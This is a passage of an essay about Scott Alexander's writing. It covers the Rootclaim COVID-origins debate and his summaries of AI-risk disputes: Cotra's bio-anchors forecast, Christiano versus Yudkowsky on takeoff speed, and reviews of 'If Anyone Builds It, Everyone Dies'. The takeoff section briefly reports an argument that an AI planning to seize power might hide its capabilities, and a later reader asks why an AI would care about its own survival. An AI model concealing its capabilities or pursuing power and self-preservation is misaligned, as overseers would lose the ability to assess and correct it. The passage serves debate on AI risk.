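Alexander compared six estimates of the odds of a lab leak versus zoonosis, from the two debaters, the two judges, himself and Daniel Filan, who had also watched the debate. They spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Without Miller's estimate the range was about seven orders of magnitude, and among the four people who weren't debating it was a factor of 50. A reader's list of the same estimates gives slightly different ranges, closer to six orders of magnitude and a factor of 80. That list has Wilf at about 500 to 1 for a lab leak, and Alexander, Filan, van Treuren and Stansifer between roughly 16 to 1 and 1,300 to 1 for zoonosis.

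Alexander called a spread of 23 orders of magnitude "fatal any way you slice it" for a method meant to settle disagreements, but that figure depends on Miller's joke slide. The spread among the four neutral people is better evidence against the method. They agreed on the answer, but a factor of 16 is enough to turn 80-20 odds one way into 80-20 the other, so they could easily have split on a closer question.

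Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in the method and see whether they reach similar answers without comparing notes. Wilf doubted that this would convince a wide audience, though he had no better idea. Alexander replied that Wilf should want to know the result for his own sake. Rootclaim's record doesn't settle whether the method works. Rootclaim says that later evidence confirmed its conclusion that rebels carried out a 2013 chemical attack in Syria. Alexander found that the confirmation came from a report connected with Rootclaim, and that Western governments still disagreed.

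Alexander's own beliefs didn't come from the method. He moved from 50-50 to 90-10, a net Bayes factor of 9. His spreadsheet ended up at 95 percent for zoonosis, but he says in a footnote that the match with his own estimate is a coincidence. An earlier version with errors in it had returned 99.999 percent, and he had planned to ignore it and go on believing 90. The spreadsheet is still useful for seeing where he and Wilf disagree.

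### Did the better debater win?

Wilf also thought Miller's debating skill drowned out the evidence. Miller seemed to remember every study he had read and had slides ready for almost any challenge. In his closing argument, Wilf said that Miller "probably knows the best in the world on origins at this point".

Alexander takes the objection seriously and illustrates it with an imaginary debate about UFOs. One debater says that aliens wouldn't cross space to circle a few fields in Kansas. The other produces a witness. When the first suggests that the witness was drunk, the second uses phone records to prove that the witness is a devout Muslim who doesn't drink. The second debater has won the exchange, but UFOs are no more plausible than before. Alexander had trouble applying this to COVID because Wilf never explained what his big picture was. Alexander had to guess that it was the laboratory's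 presence in Wuhan together with the furin site.

Prediction markets give the objection some support. A market on who would win the debate started at 70-30 for Wilf's side and swung to Miller's, while a much larger market on the lab leak itself fell only from about 70 percent to 60. Bettors in the larger market may have thought Miller was a great debater who was wrong, or most of them may not have watched the debate. Other evidence supports the verdict. A group of experienced forecasters put the probability of zoonosis at 75 percent, though they had used the debate as a source. A separate survey of 168 scientists also favored zoonosis.

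Some scientists reject such debates. In *RFK, Jr.’s cronies offered global vaccine expert Dr. Paul Offit $1 million*, Offit (2025) explains that he refused because it doesn't matter what either side says in a debate. A writer at Science-Based Medicine, a blog critical of these debates, had softened by then because people who explain science to the public can't avoid them entirely. Alexander had argued in 2024 that refusing to debate the lab leak had clearly failed, since polls showed that 66 percent of Americans believed it and 16 percent believed in a natural origin. But he trusts a debate only when the judges are experts and intelligent people are still undecided. He thinks it would be impossible to find good judges for a debate on whether the Earth is flat.

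Wilf's remedy was a written stage, in which Rootclaim now asks the sides to take turns in a shared document for 30 days, with a shrinking word limit. A live session follows, restricted to what the document contains. This would help a debater who is slow to respond in person, but not one who knows less than his opponent. Alexander liked the change but doubted it would have altered the result.

### The corrections and Wilf's reply

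Alexander held the stakes for a fee of $1,000, which he disclosed in a footnote and which gave him no obvious reason to favor either man. His handling of the numbers was a bigger problem. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to one for a lab leak to show where the figures would lead with no allowance for human error. Miller answered with his slide, which was a joke. When Wilf saw a draft of the essay, he asked Alexander to replace his high numbers with the adjusted ones on Rootclaim's site, and Alexander agreed. Miller had no adjusted numbers and didn't ask for the change, so the published table compared Wilf's adjusted odds with the unadjusted ones from Miller's slide.

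In the follow-up post on Astral Codex Ten, which Scene Wiki's *Lineage A* page dates to 9 April 2024, Alexander called this unfair to Miller. He had exchanged about 100 emails with the two debaters and published because he couldn't face any more. He also corrected a misquotation about a British man who claimed to have caught COVID in Wuhan in November 2019. Miller had said that cats very rarely die of COVID, not that the man's cat couldn't have caught it. Both errors hurt Miller, who won the debate, so they don't suggest that Alexander was favoring him.

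Wilf (2024), in *COVID origins debate*, replied on 1 April that Alexander hadn't found the time to understand the analysis. His main argument was that clusters kept appearing at seafood markets in places that had been free of COVID, though nobody thinks animals started those outbreaks. He concluded that markets must be good places for clusters to form, so the one at Huanan is no great coincidence.

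Alexander answered that investigators had traced most of these outbreaks to imported frozen food or migrant workers. At the Xinfadi market in Beijing, they traced the first infections to a booth whose owner had cut up imported salmon, and found the virus on five fish in the supplier's sealed packages. If the investigators were right, these outbreaks began when contaminated food or an infected person arrived at a market, much as Miller thinks an infected animal did in Wuhan. Wilf had asked why markets were affected more than the many other places that receive frozen food. Alexander pointed to outbreaks at docks and warehouses, and speculated that cutting up fish might put the virus into the air. Wilf had also claimed that nobody had singled out markets beforehand, but Alexander quoted warnings about them from 2004 to 2007.

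This explains the other outbreaks reasonably well, though Alexander admits China was biased towards blaming frozen food. It doesn't justify the figure of 1 in 10,000, which treats the first known patient as a random resident of Wuhan. Alexander stayed at 90-10 without working out a new factor. He answered Weissman's argument about biased case-finding but declined to address Weissman's 25,000-word Bayesian analysis, saying he was "lazy and scared and bad".

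### Since the debate

Official bodies still disagree. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. Weissman, who favors that view, also counts the FBI, German intelligence and the French National Academy of Medicine as leaning towards it. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group said that the available evidence suggested an animal origin, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory origin because China hadn't supplied the information it needed. Weissman (2026), in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, disputes the 2022 paper behind much of Miller's case and argues that the virus probably reached humans earlier and somewhere other than the market.

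Rootclaim acknowledges that it lost and paid the $100,000, but it blames the way it structured the debate and still offers to bet on a lab leak at 94 percent. Wilf has kept debating. In *The $3.3M debate*, Steve Kirsch (2025), an entrepreneur who campaigns against vaccines, describes a contest with Wilf over whether COVID vaccines killed more people than they saved. Wilf defended the vaccines. Kirsch declared that Wilf had failed, although the judges had not yet ruled.

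## What these summaries did for arguments about AI risk

The essay on Yudkowsky and Ngo began a series in which Alexander tried to summarize Yudkowsky's recent dialogues on AI safety. He followed it with "Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work", about Yudkowsky's attack on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, and then "Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds", on Astral Codex Ten. They appeared on 23 February and 4 April 2022, according to Scene Wiki's page "Yudkowsky contra Cotra on biological anchors". Alexander dropped the "Practically-A-Book Review" title for both but treats them as part of the same series.

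### Cotra's forecast

Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Alexander thought probably held most of the money in AI safety. In 2020 it asked her when human-level AI would arrive, and she answered with a 169-page report. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast version of Alexander's essay, she estimated a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

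She measured computing in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ of them. She made five guesses at how many a human-level AI would need, based on things like the human brain and all the animal brains in evolutionary history, and took a weighted average. Then she estimated how soon bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make that much computing available.

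Yudkowsky replied with a long dialogue in which he writes the lines of a character called "OpenPhil". In the passages on Scene Wiki's *Bio Anchors* page, Alexander picks out the two arguments he found most persuasive. One is that nobody should use biological anchors, because the number of operations a brain performs may be no more informative about AI than its power consumption. The other is that AI advances through unpredictable new methods, which a steady rate of improvement doesn't account for. Yudkowsky argued that if algorithms had only become 50 times more efficient since 2006, someone with 50 times the computing power should be able to match the deep learning of 2021 using methods from before deep learning.

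Alexander then separates these two arguments, which make Cotra's date less certain, from Yudkowsky's stronger claim that the date was too late. A new method could take decades to find, or need more computing than deep learning does. Forecasts can also be too early, as when the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would arrive by 2010. So Yudkowsky needed a further reason to expect AI sooner. He thought new methods would make training less like evolution and more like a human childhood, in which each experience produces much more learning.

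Alexander also reported the replies, including a calculation by Christiano that supports both sides. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold, which suggests that hardware matters more. But no realistic amount of hardware would have brought the 1995 algorithms up to the 2015 standard.

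Cotra's median now looks about twenty years too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander traces most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress than that for AI in general. Alexander puts her rate at 30 percent a year and the actual rate at about 200 percent. With some smaller errors, this led her to expect effective computing power, which counts both hardware and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

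The dispute that Alexander isolated in 2022 therefore did not center on the forecast's mistake. He had asked whether a new method would overturn the forecast, but ordinary improvements to the existing method were enough to do so. The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed at the time that the algorithm figure had little support, but mentioned it only as an aside to a different criticism.

Alexander gives Yudkowsky partial credit. He thinks no new paradigm has arrived, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI early because either deep learning would succeed or people would find something better. In *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a LessWrong writer calls this too grudging and argues that letting models compute for longer on each answer, which sped up progress from about 2024, is exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky meant. A commenter disagreed because the extra computing quickly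 becomes expensive and adds little compared with the growth in training.

The same writer thinks the crux is instead whether averaging rough guesses about a process one doesn't understand can produce a good number. Errors of a factor of two tend to cancel out, but a guess that has nothing to do with the answer can ruin the average. Alexander anticipates this objection, saying that Cotra's extreme anchors balanced each other, so dropping all but the most plausible one barely changes the result. His reply defends her average without defending her reasons for including the other anchors.

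### Christiano and the speed of takeoff

"Takeoff" means the transition from useful AI to AI that overwhelms everything else. Christiano expects it to be gradual, and Alexander takes the central disagreement from Christiano's definition of a gradual takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

When Alexander wrote, world output was doubling about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year, because 1.19 multiplied by itself four times is about 2. Doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Growth could also accelerate during the four years, say from 5 percent to 12, then 25, then 40, and output would still slightly more than double. On a path like that, people would see AI transforming the economy for several years before the most dangerous systems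 arrived. (Christiano wasn't certain of this, and still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.)

In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky says he expects growth to stay around 5 percent a year until everybody dies within seconds. Four years at that rate would add only about 22 percent to output.

Alexander sorts Yudkowsky's objections into two kinds, which the transcript mixes together. The first concerns whether progress would show up in economic statistics. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the road until it was too late to matter, and an AI planning to seize power might hide how capable it was. In either case, Christiano could be right about the technology and still be wrong about economic output, so whether his definition is met depends partly on how quickly governments approve new technology.

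The other objections are about the technology. The steps from monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each multiplied the number of neurons by about four, but only the second led to spaceships. Alexander calculates, in a comparison he calls forced, that if 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to AI research since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology, whereas AI companies will look for anything that makes their products more useful. Alexander compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department and sold millions of products as soon as it had one. Christiano persuaded him not to give the chimpanzee example much weight.

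Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about AI that improves itself. Christiano says that AI will be mediocre at this before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that feedback loops don't work so smoothly. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones and grows if it leads to 1.001. Alexander found this analogy confusing and replaced it with a story in which Elon Musk gets a brain he can edit. Similarly, the outcome in the story depends on whether each breakthrough speeds up or delays the next one.

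Alexander then guesses what Christiano would say about his version, thinks of two answers Yudkowsky might give, and rejects both. For about a page, Yudkowsky is losing an exchange he never took part in, though Alexander quotes his complaint about this style of argument straight afterwards.

Alexander explains that a slow takeoff would leave time to prepare and to bring governments on board, but he omits Yudkowsky's doubt that governments would use the time well. In the transcript, Yudkowsky says that governments had plenty of warning during COVID and still didn't rush to build more vaccine factories. Alexander may have left this out because, as Yudkowsky notes, it isn't an argument about takeoff speed. It still weakens the case for finding a slow takeoff reassuring.

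Alexander's verdict on the debate between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky is "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". After the debate, the probability that the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's prediction fell about 4 points, to 69 percent. In a survey of readers, where 1 meant strongly agreeing with Christiano and 9 with Yudkowsky, the median moved from 5 to 7. Alexander calls the two results similar, and both moved toward Yudkowsky. But the survey doesn't support "Paul absolutely", because a median of 7 is on Yudkowsky's side of the scale.

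Neither doubling has happened yet. The smooth progress that Alexander described in 2026 fits both Christiano's view and Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky expects smooth trends right up to the end. In 2022 they managed to find one bet. Yudkowsky gave AI slightly better odds than Christiano did of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025. AI systems first reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, just after the deadline Alexander gives. Their odds were close, so neither outcome would have been strong evidence about takeoff, and Alexander admitted that he hadn't followed how the bet connected to it.

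### Who used the essays

The clearest evidence of the reviews' influence is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written for a UC Berkeley competition for summaries of AI safety research. The entrant had first come across the MIRI conversations through Alexander's essay on Christiano, admired it, and set out to write a similar summary of another conversation in the series. A commenter found the entry "much more digestible than the originals".

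The entry begins with the two men's positions as Alexander described them. It quotes Christiano on why slightly worse versions of an invention usually come first. The entrant then explains Christiano's answer about chimpanzees in their own words, saying that evolution selected for genetic fitness and not for intelligence, and quotes Alexander's passage about the forgotten sales department in full. Someone who read only the entry would learn Christiano's reasoning on this point, but the only long quotation would be Alexander's.

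The entrant also added evidence that Alexander had only mentioned. The research group AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found 10 events that were large, well-supported jumps. It had deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so 10 in 38 isn't a base rate. A reader who tried to calculate one got 24 percent, and Rohin Shah thought the figure for AI might be as low as 5 percent. Alexander's essay has no comparable figures, which are directly relevant to whether gradual progress is a safe default.

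The entry shows that Alexander's essay helped someone understand the debate and explain it to others. Evidence that the essays changed anyone's mind is much harder to find. The Metaculus and survey figures measure reactions to the debate itself, before Alexander had written about it. The best-documented convert is Alexander himself, who had read the transcripts and was moved by Yudkowsky's arguments about tools and agents.

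### Judging an argument by its summary

A good summary can also lead people to argue with it instead of the original. In September 2025, Alexander reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before it went on sale. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery published a response to his review without having read the book. Another LessWrong user, who had read the book, then reviewed her response.

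This user thought Panickssery was almost bound to attack a weaker version of the book, since she had only Alexander's account to go on. She replied that she hadn't meant to review the book. She also knew MIRI's arguments from elsewhere, and had criticized the case for danger "as presented by Scott", acknowledging that the book might make that case better. The user had misquoted her on this point by putting the claim in quotation marks without its mention of Alexander, and apologized, blaming dictation software.

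Panickssery's defense works for some of her criticisms. She doubts that AI trained by current methods will pursue a single goal as relentlessly as MIRI expects, and that can be discussed without reading the new book. But she couldn't know whether the book included explanations that Alexander left out. She conceded that her response was somewhat sloppy and that she should have put her point about evolution differently.

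The discussion did make some progress. Panickssery said she expected warnings because she didn't expect a fast takeoff. When somebody asked what might change her mind, she gave a less than 10 percent chance that annual economic growth would exceed 10 percent in any of the next ten years. At that rate, output doubles in a little over seven years, so she doubted that even the early stages of Christiano's gradual takeoff would come within ten years.

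Few skeptics had been able to read the book. Someone who helped send out advance copies explained that the organizers were wary of people who might undermine the project before the audience could check their criticisms. They wanted people to "read the book, rather than relying on others for their views". The same person admitted that this biased the early discussion, though several critical journalists had received copies. Anyone who relied on early reviews therefore depended partly on the organizers' choice of reviewers. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review, names Alexander among the prominent bloggers who recommended the book.

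*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by a reader with a background in social science and national security who says Alexander's review led them to the book. They had thought extinction from AI was far-fetched and suspected that companies used the idea as advertising. The book made the danger seem more plausible but didn't convince them. They wanted to know why an AI would care about its own survival, and why there would be no period in which it was strong enough to attack but weak enough to lose. The second question is close to Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky. Because the reader had read the book, they could quote the passage they were disputing.

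Even an accurate summary can influence readers by how it introduces the two sides. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* recalls that Alexander's 2022 essay contrasted Cotra's 169 pages of equations and graphs with a fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky defeats a character called Humbali, who begs him to be humbler. It says this made Cotra seem the sensible one. One commenter added that any bureaucracy can commission a long report, and that people should judge only whether the reasoning is valid and the answer right. Alexander described the two documents fairly, but the contrast gave readers a reason to favor Cotra that had nothing to do with when AI would arrive.

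The strongest complaint of misrepresentation came from the economist Tyler Cowen. In a March 2023 post, Alexander accused him of the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", the reasoning that because nobody can predict what AI will do, things will probably be fine. In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links*, Cowen called the post "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote". He said Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI development will go ahead anyway, as well as his argument about competition with China and his view that people can't make AI much safer until they have seen more of it. He also objected that Alexander considered only arguments that fit the categories of LessWrong posts.

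Alexander still uses the term. In his 2026 essay on Cotra he applies it to "bad-faith critics" of her forecast, without mentioning Cowen. If Cowen's main point was that nobody can stop AI, Alexander didn't answer it by showing that uncertainty doesn't make AI safe. But he wrote his post on Cowen as a rebuttal and didn't try to present both sides the way he does in the essays on Ngo and Christiano.
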